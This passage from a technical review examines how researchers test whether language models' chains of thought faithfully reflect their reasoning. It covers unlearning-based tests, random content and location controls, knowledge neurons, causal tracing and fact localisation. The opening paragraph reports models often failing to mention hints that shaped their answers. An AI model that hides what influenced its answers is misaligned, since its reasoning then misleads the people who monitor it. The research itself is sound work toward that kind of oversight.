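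Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains per question to see whether the models would mention the hint given more attempts. With 16 attempts, Gemma mentioned the professor at least once for almost 90% of questions. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, extra attempts made little difference for the small models. Incompleteness is a reasonable explanation for the professor's hint, but a much weaker one for the others.

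### Training models towards each kind of faithfulness

Tests on fixed chains can't show whether improving one kind of faithfulness would improve the other. Sun and colleagues studied this with FaithMATE, a framework that trains a model to write chains that score higher on a chosen test. The model writes 40 chains for each question, and the framework picks the best and worst by their test scores. The model then learns either to imitate the best chain or, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), to make the best chain more likely relative to the worst. NPO is derived from DPO but uses only the rejected response in each pair.

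Their parametric test is FUR with a finer score. Where the hard score asks whether any step changes the answer, this one gives the proportion of the $T$ steps that do:

$$\text{ff}_{\text{cont}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[y \neq y^{(i)*}\big]$$

A long chain therefore no longer has an automatic advantage. On OpenBookQA, the three untrained models scored between 0.14 and 0.22. Training directly on this score raised it by an average of 0.048. Training on a contextual test, which replaces the chain with filler, raised it by 0.040, but training on inserted mistakes raised it by only 0.010.

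Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable target, because training towards it improved contextual scores more consistently than the reverse. The difference is small, and it depends on one training run. They left out the run that trained Llama-3.1-8B by imitation on the parametric score for LogiQA, a set of logic questions, because its contextual scores were exceptionally poor. They kept the matching runs for contextual targets. Treating both directions alike gives these counts of improved scores:

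| Direction of transfer | Without imitation training of Llama on LogiQA | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric training, contextual scores | 47 of 55 (85%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Contextual training, parametric scores | 36 of 44 (82%) | 40 of 48 (83%) |

Neither direction is clearly more consistent, but the counts indicate that the two kinds of faithfulness tend to rise together. Exceptions include Gemma-3-4B on LogiQA, where DPO training on the test that cuts chains short lowered the parametric score by 0.066, with a confidence interval well below zero.

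The contextual tests don't always give consistent results either. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the mistake test rewards sensitivity to changes in the text and the paraphrase test rewards stability. Average scores rose together, but the chains that improved most were largely different between tests. Of the 20 chains with the largest parametric gains in Qwen2.5-7B, at most three were also among the 20 with the largest gains on any one contextual test.

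## Comparing a targeted change with a random one

A model may change its answer after unlearning a reasoning step because it has lost the knowledge in that step. But almost any large enough change to the weights alters some answers, especially where the model's top answers had similar probabilities. To show that a particular step matters, an experimenter has to know how often the same answer would change after a similar intervention unrelated to the step.

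Tutek and colleagues acknowledge that a test of parametric faithfulness needs controls to rule out other causes of a changed answer. Their controls, specificity and MMLU accuracy, measure damage on other questions. They don't measure how often the model would change its answer to the tested question after unlearning something irrelevant.

### How chance changes accumulate

FUR counts a chain as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the direct answer. Suppose each round of unlearning has a probability $p$ of changing the answer by accident, and that the accidents are independent. A chain of $n$ steps then passes by chance with probability

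$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At 5% per step, this gives about 23% for five steps and 40% for ten. The hard score also gives each step five chances to change the answer, because FUR checks the answer after each of the five training passes and one different answer is enough (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026, *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*).

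The published results don't fit the simplifying assumption that unlearning each step affects the answer independently. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning a single step changed Llama-3-8B's answer 19.8% of the time. If these changes were independent, they would affect about 48% of three-step chains. The chains were longer than that on average, but Tutek and colleagues found changed answers for only 39.6% of them. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate per step was 23.8%, which would affect about 74% of five-step chains. Its chains were also longer than that on average, but only 64.4% had a changed answer. The changes therefore cluster in certain chains. Several steps of a chain may rely on the same fact, or the model may be so unsure of some answers that unlearning almost anything changes them, which would produce clusters even if none of the steps mattered.

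The finer score that Sun and colleagues use removes the advantage of long chains, but it still counts accidental changes as evidence of faithfulness.

### Random content and random location

An experimenter can randomise either what the model unlearns or where in the weights the unlearning takes place.

A content control changes the sentence being unlearned but edits the same part of the model. In the running example, one copy of the model unlearns "The Burj Khalifa is located in the UAE" and another unlearns an unrelated sentence of similar length, with training restricted to the same matrices in both. If the first copy changes its answer more often, the content of the sentence probably matters.

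A location control makes the same edit in different layers. One copy of the model unlearns the sentence about the Burj Khalifa in layers identified by causal tracing, and the other unlearns it in the same number of randomly chosen layers. If the answer changes more often in the first copy, the layers identified by causal tracing influence it more. This comparison alone can't show that the influence is specific to the Burj Khalifa, because changing those layers may disrupt every kind of answer.

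### Irrelevant and shuffled steps

Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran two content controls for FUR, each applying the usual unlearning procedure to a substitute for the reasoning step. The first substitute was a sentence from another chain in the dataset, chosen to be similar in length to the original step and to share as few content words with it as possible. The second was the original step with its words shuffled. Each cell below gives the percentage of chains whose answer changed after unlearning real, irrelevant and shuffled steps, in that order.

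| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 68.2 / 36.4 / 56.6 | 40.6 / 22.3 / 27.4 | 14.2 / 13.8 / 12.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 69.6 / 41.7 / 51.8 | 43.1 / 23.9 / 28.9 | 25.0 / 17.8 / 16.0 |
| Sports | 63.1 / 62.5 / 50.0 | 26.9 / 17.0 / 19.3 | 26.8 / 22.2 / 23.2 |
| StrategyQA | 69.4 / 41.6 / 45.7 | 34.4 / 25.3 / 23.1 | 25.0 / 29.7 / 29.7 |
| Average | 67.6 / 45.6 / 51.0 | 36.3 / 22.1 / 24.7 | 22.8 / 20.9 / 20.4 |

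In the 8B model, unlearning real steps changed the answer for 36.3% of chains, and unlearning irrelevant ones changed it for 22.1%, about three fifths as many. In one example, the model had to name an object that refracts light and chose eyeglasses. It changed its answer after unlearning the step that identified eyeglasses as a good example, but also after unlearning the irrelevant sentence "It could take years or even decades for them to decompose naturally."

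Unlearning irrelevant steps changed answers more often than the specificity scores suggested. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, Tutek and colleagues reported a specificity of 98.3%, which means that 1.7% of answers to other questions changed. Even if such changes were independent across steps, they would affect only about 13% of chains with eight steps, whereas Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that irrelevant steps changed the answer in 22.3% of all chains. The gap probably arises partly because specificity averages over the five passes, while the hard score counts a change after any of them. The training text also includes the question being tested, so unlearning may disturb the answer to that question more than the answers to others.

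Longer chains changed more often, as expected under Tutek and colleagues' rule, but the rates for irrelevant and shuffled steps also rose with length. A higher score for longer chains is therefore not good evidence that models rely more on their reasoning when a problem needs more steps.

The controls also weaken the argument that a rewritten chain of thought shows the model had used the unlearned step. Mitsuhashi and colleagues compared chains from before and after unlearning using ROUGE, which measures overlapping words and phrases and equals 1 for identical texts. In the 8B model, the average score was 0.35 after unlearning a real step and 0.48 after unlearning an unrelated sentence. Even the control therefore changed much of the wording, although ROUGE doesn't measure whether the new chain supported a different answer.

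### Words and propositions

Shuffling a step is meant to destroy the fact it states while keeping its vocabulary. If shuffled steps change as many answers as real ones, the model may have lost associations with individual words rather than a piece of knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, the 3B model's answers changed 31.8 points more often after real steps than after irrelevant ones, but shuffled steps produced 20.2 points of that difference.

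However, Mitsuhashi and colleagues note that a model may be able to infer the original content from the shuffled words. "Khalifa the located Burj UAE is in" makes little sense, but training a model to make "UAE" less likely after "Khalifa" and "Burj" may still weaken the link between the building and the country. The gap between real and shuffled steps could therefore underestimate the effect of the fact itself.

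Some steps state the answer, such as "Eyeglasses (A) are a great example", and unlearning one can change the model's answer simply because the step names it. An irrelevant sentence usually doesn't contain the answer, so comparing it with the real step counts this change as an effect of the step's content. Comparing the real step with a shuffled version helps because both contain the same words. In the 8B model, unlearning real steps still changed the answer 11.6 percentage points more often than unlearning shuffled ones.

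### The largest model

At 70B, the average difference between real and irrelevant steps was only 1.9 points, and on StrategyQA irrelevant steps changed more answers than real ones. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to reach the same answer, so losing one piece of knowledge matters less. They leave testing this hypothesis to later work.

A simpler explanation is that the unlearning was poorly calibrated. The 70B runs used the learning rates that Tutek and colleagues had chosen for the 8B model, and the relation between learning rate and efficacy varies widely even among small models. The intervention may therefore have failed to remove the content from the 70B model, in which case the results don't show that the model can answer without it.

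Mitsuhashi and colleagues report no confidence intervals. If we assume about 200 usable chains per dataset and treat the conditions as separate samples, the average difference is roughly 14 ± 4 points at 8B and 2 ± 4 points at 70B. The 8B result is unlikely to be due to chance. At 70B, the difference could be zero, and the negative result on StrategyQA is about one standard error below zero.

### Whether to subtract the control rate

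Mitsuhashi and colleagues correct the score by subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{control}} = \text{FF} - \text{FF}_{\text{control}}$$

where FF is the percentage of chains with a changed answer. For Llama-3-8B and irrelevant steps, this gives 36.3 − 22.1 = 14.2 points. The result is useful as a measure of how much the content adds, but it isn't necessarily the percentage of chains that depend on the content.

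Suppose that general disturbance would change the answer for the same 22.1% of chains whatever the model unlearned, and that every chain that depends on its content changes too. Some chains may belong to both groups. If none do, 14.2% depend on the content. If all the disturbed chains also depend on it, the figure is the full 36.3%. If the two causes are independent, the percentage $c$ satisfies

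$$1 - (1 - c)(1 - 0.221) = 0.363, \qquad c = \frac{0.363 - 0.221}{1 - 0.221} \approx 18\%$$

For the 3B model, subtraction gives 22%, assuming independence gives 40%, and the upper limit is 67.6%. The more answers the control changes, the less we can learn about individual chains from the difference. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which studies interventions for deciding when a model can stop reasoning, addresses this problem by discarding any state where random interventions have a large effect, even if the targeted intervention has a much larger one.

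Even the lower limit of 14.2% holds only if both conditions caused the same general disturbance, which Mitsuhashi and colleagues can't establish. They found that unlearning an irrelevant sentence reduced the original step's probability only 11% as much as unlearning the step itself, so the control mostly spared the content it was supposed to spare. But they don't report how well the model unlearned the irrelevant sentence. Specificity mostly stayed above 95% in the controls, but this measure had already failed to detect most of the accidental changes.

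An unrelated sentence could disturb the model by a different amount than a real step because it is surprising in its new place. The slope of a word's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, which is 0.1 for a word with a probability of 90% and 0.99 for one with a probability of 1%. Training against an unrelated sentence may therefore produce larger gradients than training against one the model wrote itself, although the optimiser can even this out. Mitsuhashi and colleagues recognise that some sentences may change the parameters more than others of the same length. If irrelevant sentences disturb the model more than real steps do, subtracting their effect removes too much.

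Subtraction is therefore a reasonable check on whether the content has any effect. To estimate how many chains are faithful, an experimenter would need to match the disturbance across conditions and look at which chains change in each, not just how many.

### Knowledge neurons and their baseline

Both of Mitsuhashi and colleagues' controls update the same matrices as FUR, so they say nothing about location. An early comparison of locations comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, and looked for single entries in the MLP layers' intermediate vectors, called neurons, that help to express a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). For a neuron with the value $\bar{w}$ on a given prompt, they computed

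$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

where $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's value is scaled by $\alpha$. They kept neurons that had high scores on several different prompts for the same fact, about four per fact on average.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.0%, and doubling their values raised it by 31.2%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues picked a similar number of neurons by how active they were. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by 1.5%, and doubling their values lowered it by 1.3%.

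The baseline neurons were chosen for high activity, not at random. This makes them a demanding control in one respect, because zeroing an inactive neuron would do nothing. But many of them were active for all kinds of facts. Two facts with different relations shared an average of 1.92 baseline neurons and only 0.09 knowledge neurons. The comparison shows that the attribution method finds more influential neurons than selecting by activity does, but it doesn't show how randomly chosen neurons would perform.

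The size of the difference is also less surprising than it looks, because Dai and colleagues selected neurons largely by the effect they then measured. If only one neuron varies, as in the formula above, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability lost when that neuron is set to zero. They used a 20-step approximation of this integral to select neurons. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, avoids this circularity by choosing attention heads on one set of examples and testing them on another. The five selected heads in GPT-2 small still had a much larger effect than matched random heads on the new examples.

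Dai and colleagues compared changing facts through knowledge neurons with making the same change at random neurons. For each knowledge neuron, they subtracted the embedding of the old answer from the corresponding column of the second MLP matrix and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The model's prediction changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became its top prediction in 34.4%. The same change at an equal number of random neurons altered the prediction in 4.7% of cases and never produced the new answer.

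This is a true control for location, since the content stays the same and only the neurons differ. But a column affects the output only in proportion to its neuron's activity, and many of the randomly chosen neurons may have been nearly inactive on the prompt. A fairer control would draw at random from neurons about as active as the targeted ones.

An edit's effect can also differ clearly from a baseline even when the edit changes few answers. Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar and found a neuron in BERT that responded to plural words such as "these" and "those". Suppressing it made plural words much less likely, but edits to the neurons for singular and plural reversed the model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in at most 5.2% of cases.

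### What has to match

A random control is only informative if the two interventions are equally strong in other respects.

**Number and kind of parameters.** *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) sets its thresholds so that the chosen and random locations contain the same number of parameters. Equal numbers may not be enough, because a random sample from the whole model can come mostly from unimportant modules. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) therefore draws random neurons from each type of attention and MLP matrix separately. It also adds a control with large-weight neurons, since a set of neurons might otherwise look special only because its weights are large.

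The same learning rate can move two sets of weights by different distances, so the experimenter has to measure both changes to match their sizes. Matching is easier for activations. *VERS* (2026) adds a vector to a model's activations at a paragraph break to make it express more doubt about its reasoning. In places where the model had not shown doubt, its next paragraph began with doubt 35.1% of the time with this vector and 6.5% of the time with a random vector of the same length. The edit was kept weak because at higher strengths the control vectors also changed how often the model expressed doubt.

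The two interventions being compared should be about equally effective. If training at one site makes a sentence 60% less likely and training at another makes it only 20% less likely, the answers may differ because the second intervention failed. In a content control, the probability of the irrelevant sentence must likewise fall by about as much as that of the relevant one.

**General damage.** The model should lose about the same amount of unrelated ability in each condition. For unlearning, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, achieve this by mixing the weights from before and after training:

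$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

They increase $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and compare methods at the point where the model's performance on other material has fallen to 95% of its original value.

It is usually hard to match a targeted change and a random one on efficacy, size and damage all at once. A random layer may need a higher learning rate to reach the same efficacy, which makes the change larger and may increase the damage. An experimenter can match efficacy and report size and damage, then repeat the comparison with damage matched instead. If the localised site has a larger effect in only one of these comparisons, the result depends on which quantity was matched.

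### A two-by-two design

Combining the two controls gives four conditions. Suppose an experimenter unlearns either real or irrelevant steps, in either the localised layers or randomly chosen ones, and matches the strength of unlearning across conditions as closely as possible. The percentages in this example are invented and give the share of chains whose answer changed.

| Content unlearned | Localised site | Random site | Difference between sites |
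|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning step | 36% | 30% | 6 points |
| An irrelevant sentence | 22% | 21% | 1 point |
| Difference between contents | 14 points | 9 points | 5 points |

The content effect is 14 points at the localised site and 9 at the random site, so localisation adds 5 points. Comparing the sites first gives the same result, because the localised site raises the rate by 6 points for the reasoning step and 1 point for an irrelevant sentence. Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction:

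$$(36 - 22) - (30 - 21) = (36 - 30) - (22 - 21) = 5$$

An experimenter who had only the left-hand column would find a content effect of 14 points and might credit all of it to the localised layers, although 9 of those points also appear elsewhere. An experimenter who had only the top row would find a location effect of 6 points without knowing that 1 of those points is unrelated to the content.

If an irrelevant sentence had raised the rate at the localised site to 27%, the content effect there would have been 9 points, the same as at the random site. The localised layers would then be more sensitive to disturbance in general, with no special connection to the step.

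An interaction between percentages also depends on how close they are to 0% or 100%. If a weak intervention at either site already changes 90% of answers, there is little room for a difference. Huang warns of the same problem at the other extreme, where a model already performs so badly that removing a component can hardly make it worse, and recommends a continuous measure. For reasoning steps, researchers could measure the fall in the probability of the original answer as well as the number of changed answers.

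### Testing the difference

With separate samples of 200 chains in each condition, the 14-point content effect would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points, and the 5-point interaction would have one of about ±12 points. This sample would be enough to detect the content effect but not to determine whether localisation adds anything. Each condition would need about 1,200 chains for the interaction's interval to just exclude zero.

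Using the same chains in every condition usually makes the comparison more precise, because some questions are easier to disturb than others. Suppose that out of 200 chains, 28 change under both the real and the irrelevant step, 44 only under the real step, and 16 only under the irrelevant one. The totals are again 36% and 22%, but the interval around the difference narrows to about ±7 points. McNemar's test uses only the chains where the two conditions disagree, here 44 against 16. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the step's content made no difference. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses this test, together with random neurons from the same layers, to confirm a small loss of accuracy on general-knowledge questions, about 2.4 percentage points.

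To estimate the interaction, the experimenter can compute the difference between differences for each chain and then bootstrap the average, resampling the questions many times to see how much the average varies. Steps from one chain should stay together in the resampling because their results tend to cluster. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) bootstraps over questions and also measures technical noise. Repeating an intervention with a different batch size and calculation procedure moved results by up to 0.5 logits in some models, which could change an answer that was nearly tied.

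Each condition also needs several random draws, since a single irrelevant sentence or random set of layers may be unusual. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a few random sets of neurons happened to include vital ones and had very large effects. More draws kept increasing the spread, so it could not serve as a unit for measuring how exceptional a targeted effect was. An experimenter can instead rank the targeted effect among the random ones. If $b$ out of $R$ random draws have an effect at least as large, the p-value is

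$$\frac{b + 1}{R + 1}$$

With 20 random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. *Calibrated concept profiles* compares each of 16 targeted sets with 320 random sets, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/321, just below 0.05/16, the strictest threshold needed to correct for 16 tests. By the end of the model's training, 8 of the 16 targeted sets had a larger effect than every random set they were compared with.

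Running many random draws is hard with unlearning because each one is slow. Sun and colleagues needed 20 minutes per question for FUR. At that rate, 20 random draws for each of 200 questions would take about 56 days on one processor. A few draws per chain over many chains would be more practical. This can show whether targeted unlearning has a larger effect on average, but not which individual steps matter.

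### Nearest results on facts

No published study appears to have crossed content and location in this way for reasoning steps. Mitsuhashi and colleagues varied the content at a fixed location. FUR would need some modification because it updates every layer, so it has no localised site to compare with a random one.

Lee and colleagues tested whether unlearning facts works better when it targets the place where they are stored. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on invented information about fictitious authors. For part of this information, they let training change only a randomly chosen 10% of the vectors in the second MLP matrices, so that they knew where it was stored. They then tried to make the models unlearn that part by changing either those vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere. Across the two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of success,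 none of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference, and changing the random set sometimes worked slightly better.

The training had put the facts in a known place, yet unlearning worked as well elsewhere. So if unlearning the Burj Khalifa's location has the same effect in localised and random layers, the location control has failed, but the localised layers may still store the fact. The model may produce less of the unlearned content because the random layers have learned to counteract it.

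Unlearning in the right place may still be harder to reverse. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) stored invented personal details in known sets of individual weights. One unlearning method changed only the weights that held the details to be forgotten. After further training on other people's details, models treated with this method revealed the fewest forgotten email addresses. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO, a method without access to the location, was about as resistant to this retraining. The methods used different training objectives, so location may not explain all of the difference for email addresses.

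### What a larger effect at the localised site supports

Suppose an experiment on reasoning steps did find the pattern in the invented example, with narrow enough intervals. The conclusion would depend on three premises:

1. The interventions had equal efficacy and caused equal general damage. Otherwise, the localised site may only have received a stronger intervention.
2. At the localised site, unlearning the step changed more direct answers than unlearning irrelevant content. This supports the claim that the answer depends on something in the step. To attribute the dependence to the fact and not to its vocabulary, the experimenter would also need a control with shuffled words or something similar.
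3. This content effect was larger at the localised site than at random sites. This supports the claim that changes to the localised parameters affect the dependence more than changes to other parameters of the same number and kind.

Together, the premises support the conclusion that the direct answer depends specifically on the step's content, and that the localised site influences this dependence more than random sites do. They don't show that the site is the only place the model stores the knowledge. In the example, unlearning the step at random sites still changed the answer 9 percentage points more often than unlearning irrelevant sentences there. The localised layers might also pass on or amplify knowledge that the model stores elsewhere.

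They also do not show that the model uses the written step, because in all four conditions it answers with no reasoning in its context.

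## Whether localisation finds the parameters that matter

Comparing unlearning in localised layers with unlearning in random ones is only useful if the localised layers matter more to the fact. In most tests, knowing where a fact was stored helped little in predicting where an intervention would work. Causal tracing, which restores clean activations in a damaged run, seems a natural way to find the layers that matter. If the traces of one fact peak around layer 6 and those of another around layer 18, an edit to layer 6 should work better on the first fact. Researchers have tested this idea with edits, unlearning, and facts they planted in known weights.

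### Tracing effects and edit success

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP contributions of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to write a false object $o^*$ into a single layer, and repeated this for nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success by

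$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Qatar" from 2% to 95% scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. ROME still reached an average score of 99% at layer 6. Facts with larger tracing effects at that layer were slightly harder to overwrite there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

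Hase and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the scores. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures exaggerate the difference between the two predictors. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from poor edits to the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. Scores on reworded prompts are a better test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance. Adding the tracing effect explained another 2.4 percentage points, which is statistically significant but too little to help anyone choose a layer.

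Tracing added only 0.2 points even for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so the result probably isn't explained by facts being spread across every layer. The conclusion was the same with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

### Erasing, amplifying and forcing a fact

ROME inserts a new fact, whereas causal tracing measures how well the model recovers the old one. To test whether this mismatch explained the lack of a link between tracing results and editing success, Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit. They made each kind with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The ranges below cover all four methods.

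| Goal of the edit | In the running example | Variance explained by the layer | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | Make "Qatar" likely | 67.7% to 94.7% | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Reverse the trace | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject | 6.7% to 75.1% | 0 to 1.5 points |
| Erase the fact | Make "UAE" unlikely | 64.3% to 92.5% | 0 to 0.3 points |
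| Amplify the fact | Make "UAE" more likely | 38.3% to 90.5% | 0 to 1.1 points |
| Force the fact | Make "UAE" likely even when noise hides the subject | 34.5% to 69.7% | 0.3 to 3.2 points |

Forcing a fact is closest to causal tracing because the aim of both is to recover the right answer from a damaged input. It was the only case where tracing added more than 1.5 points, and even there the choice of layer was a much better predictor than tracing.

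Layers build up information gradually, so an edit to one layer may override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some of them do. They conclude that tracing shows where the model's representations carry information about a fact, whereas editing requires knowing where a change to the weights will best alter the model's output. They still consider tracing useful for understanding models, since it helped reveal the role of the subject's last token.

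### Random attention heads that work as well

Hase and colleagues compared facts and layers, but in many studies researchers use a simpler argument. They change a model at chosen locations, find that its behaviour changes more than after the same intervention at random locations, and conclude that the behaviour is localised at the chosen ones. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a case where this argument looked convincing.

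They worked with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and tried to make its answers to TruthfulQA questions more truthful. Following an earlier method called inference-time intervention, they trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answer, they changed the output $o_h$ of each selected head to

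$$o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h u_h$$

Here $u_h$ is the difference between the head's average output for truthful answers and for false ones, $\sigma_h$ is how much its outputs vary in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They scored the answers by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, because a model can avoid saying anything false by giving noncommittal answers. The selected heads did much better than 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

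But the vector $u_h$ comes from the same activations that determined which heads to select. If a head's output barely distinguishes truthful answers from false ones, $u_h$ will be mostly noise, so random heads received a worse intervention as well as being in a different place. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best intervention at each set of heads. They changed the outputs to

$$o_h + \langle a, o\rangle\, b_h$$

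where $o$ contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, and training on pairs of truthful and false answers determines $a$ and $b_h$. With these trained interventions, the selected heads worked about as well as training the attention output matrices in every layer. The same random heads that had failed before were often just as good.

Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the full training, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The originally selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank fixed answers, so they may have a special role. But their large advantage in written answers had come from how Wang and Veitch built the first intervention.

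The same can happen in a test of reasoning steps. Suppose an experimenter finds a learning rate that works well in the localised layers and then uses it in random layers. If unlearning in the random layers changes fewer answers, the reason may be that the learning rate was wrong for those layers.

### Writing a behaviour and destroying one

ROME makes a model output "Qatar", and Wang and Veitch made a model more truthful; both interventions introduce a new behaviour. Each layer adds to the hidden state that later layers receive, so an experimenter can often produce the same output by intervening at any one of many places.

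Location should matter more for removing a behaviour the model already has. Suppose layer 6 adds 5 to the logit of "UAE" whenever the model processes "Burj Khalifa", and an experimenter tries to remove this fact by training only layer 12. Layer 12 can learn to subtract 5, which on the training prompt looks the same as deleting the contribution from layer 6. But another prompt may trigger the contribution from layer 6 without the subtraction in layer 12, and "UAE" will then return, because the training only added a new behaviour that hides the old one.

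An unlearning method that only lowers the probability of an answer can succeed in either way. The erasure edits by Hase and colleagues are of this kind, and tracing did not help with them either. It added at most 0.3 points on the original prompts and 0.5 points on reworded ones. With ROME and MEMIT, its contribution was not statistically significant on either set of prompts. The negative result for tracing therefore also holds for edits that make a fact less likely. Hase and colleagues did not test whether the old fact was still in the weights.

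Wang and Veitch's result carries over less directly, because they never tried to remove a behaviour. A random head that can be trained to make a model truthful may be of little use for removing truthfulness the model already has. But their warning about random controls applies to both adding and removing a behaviour.

Lee and colleagues tested removal more directly with planted facts. Unlearning worked as well in a random set of MLP vectors as in the set that held the facts. Ordinary unlearning uses only the final output, so it could have made poor use of the right location. To check this, they trained one of the models to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a version that had never learned the facts. Changing the other vectors still reproduced these outputs about as well as changing the ones that held the facts.

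Both sets of vectors were spread across the model, so a typical layer contained some of each. One vector can compensate for another in the same layer before the result reaches later layers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of individual vectors matters little, but it doesn't test whether the choice of layers matters.

Lee and colleagues also tried three existing localisation methods, which choose vectors by their activity or by how training would change them. They used NPO to unlearn information about fictitious authors, which the models had learned with no restriction on where it was stored. In both models and on both measures of success, random vectors gave a better balance between forgetting and retention than the vectors chosen by any of the three methods. The methods may have picked the wrong vectors, or vectors that other knowledge also depends on.

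Even when a fact's location is known, the fact can be harder to remove without damaging other knowledge if the two share structure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) treats this as a separate question from location and tests it by controlling, during training, how much the knowledge to be forgotten overlaps with the rest.

### Facts planted in known weights

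LACUNA, a test set that Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, also fixes the location of knowledge before the model learns it. They divided 1,200 invented personal profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the last two layers and a few other components. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all weights. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorise the profiles reliably.

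After unlearning three of the groups, they measured localisation precision, the probability that a random weight from those groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A weight's score reflects how much it changed, or whether the change reversed what the model had learned. A value of 0.5 means the method targeted the right weights no better than chance. For email addresses in a model with 1 billion parameters, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, reached only 0.515. OracleGrad, which is allowed to change only the correct weights, reached 0.915. Yet SimNPO made the model forget the addresses almost as well as OracleGrad did, though it harmed the model's general abilities somewhat more.

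An unlearning method can therefore suppress a fact without concentrating its changes where the fact is stored. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found something similar for concepts learned in ordinary training. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the parameter vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppressed the model's use of them. Removing the vectors directly also removed the model's knowledge of the concept.

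The main evidence for precise unlearning in LACUNA is that retraining brought back forgotten email addresses least often after OracleGrad. OracleGrad had no such advantage for phone numbers, and in the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, a third method, MemFlex, leaked none. Boglioni and colleagues did not apply OracleGrad's training objective to a random set of weights of the same size, a control that would have isolated the effect of location.

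In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked whether accurate localisation predicts which intervention works better. They planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in its original weights or in added LoRA matrices. Their localisation method distinguished the two locations with an AUROC of 0.981, meaning that it correctly ranked a random pair of facts, one from each location, about 98% of the time. They then unlearned each of 36 facts once in each place, with about 6 million adjustable parameters each time. Unlearning worked better in the place that stored the fact for only 17 of the 36 facts.

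Unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, which could explain why a fact's location matched the better method only about as often as chance. If each location held half of the facts, as the paired design suggests, the number of matches could only have been 17 or 19, however much location mattered otherwise. LoRA seems to have been more effective wherever the fact was stored. The experiment shows that knowing a fact's location isn't enough to choose an intervention, but it doesn't rule out an effect of location, because the two interventions also changed different kinds of parameters.

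Their other comparisons keep the kind of parameter fixed. Each method selected columns of the MLP layers' second matrices, up to the same total size, and Qian and colleagues scored the result by how much the model forgot minus the damage to other abilities. On information about fictitious authors, random columns did better than seven of the nine existing or control methods they tested, including one based on where the information seemed to be stored. On LACUNA, the ranking was different:

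| Training objective | Random columns | Columns chosen by storage | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 5.11 | 5.84 | 6.54 |
| SimNPO | 1.04 | 1.49 | 1.75 |

The advantage of storage-based selection on LACUNA may come from favouring columns that are active when the model recalls the profiles, where changes have more effect. It probably does not come from finding the planted weights, because Boglioni and colleagues chose those weights individually at random, so every column contains nearly the same proportion of them.

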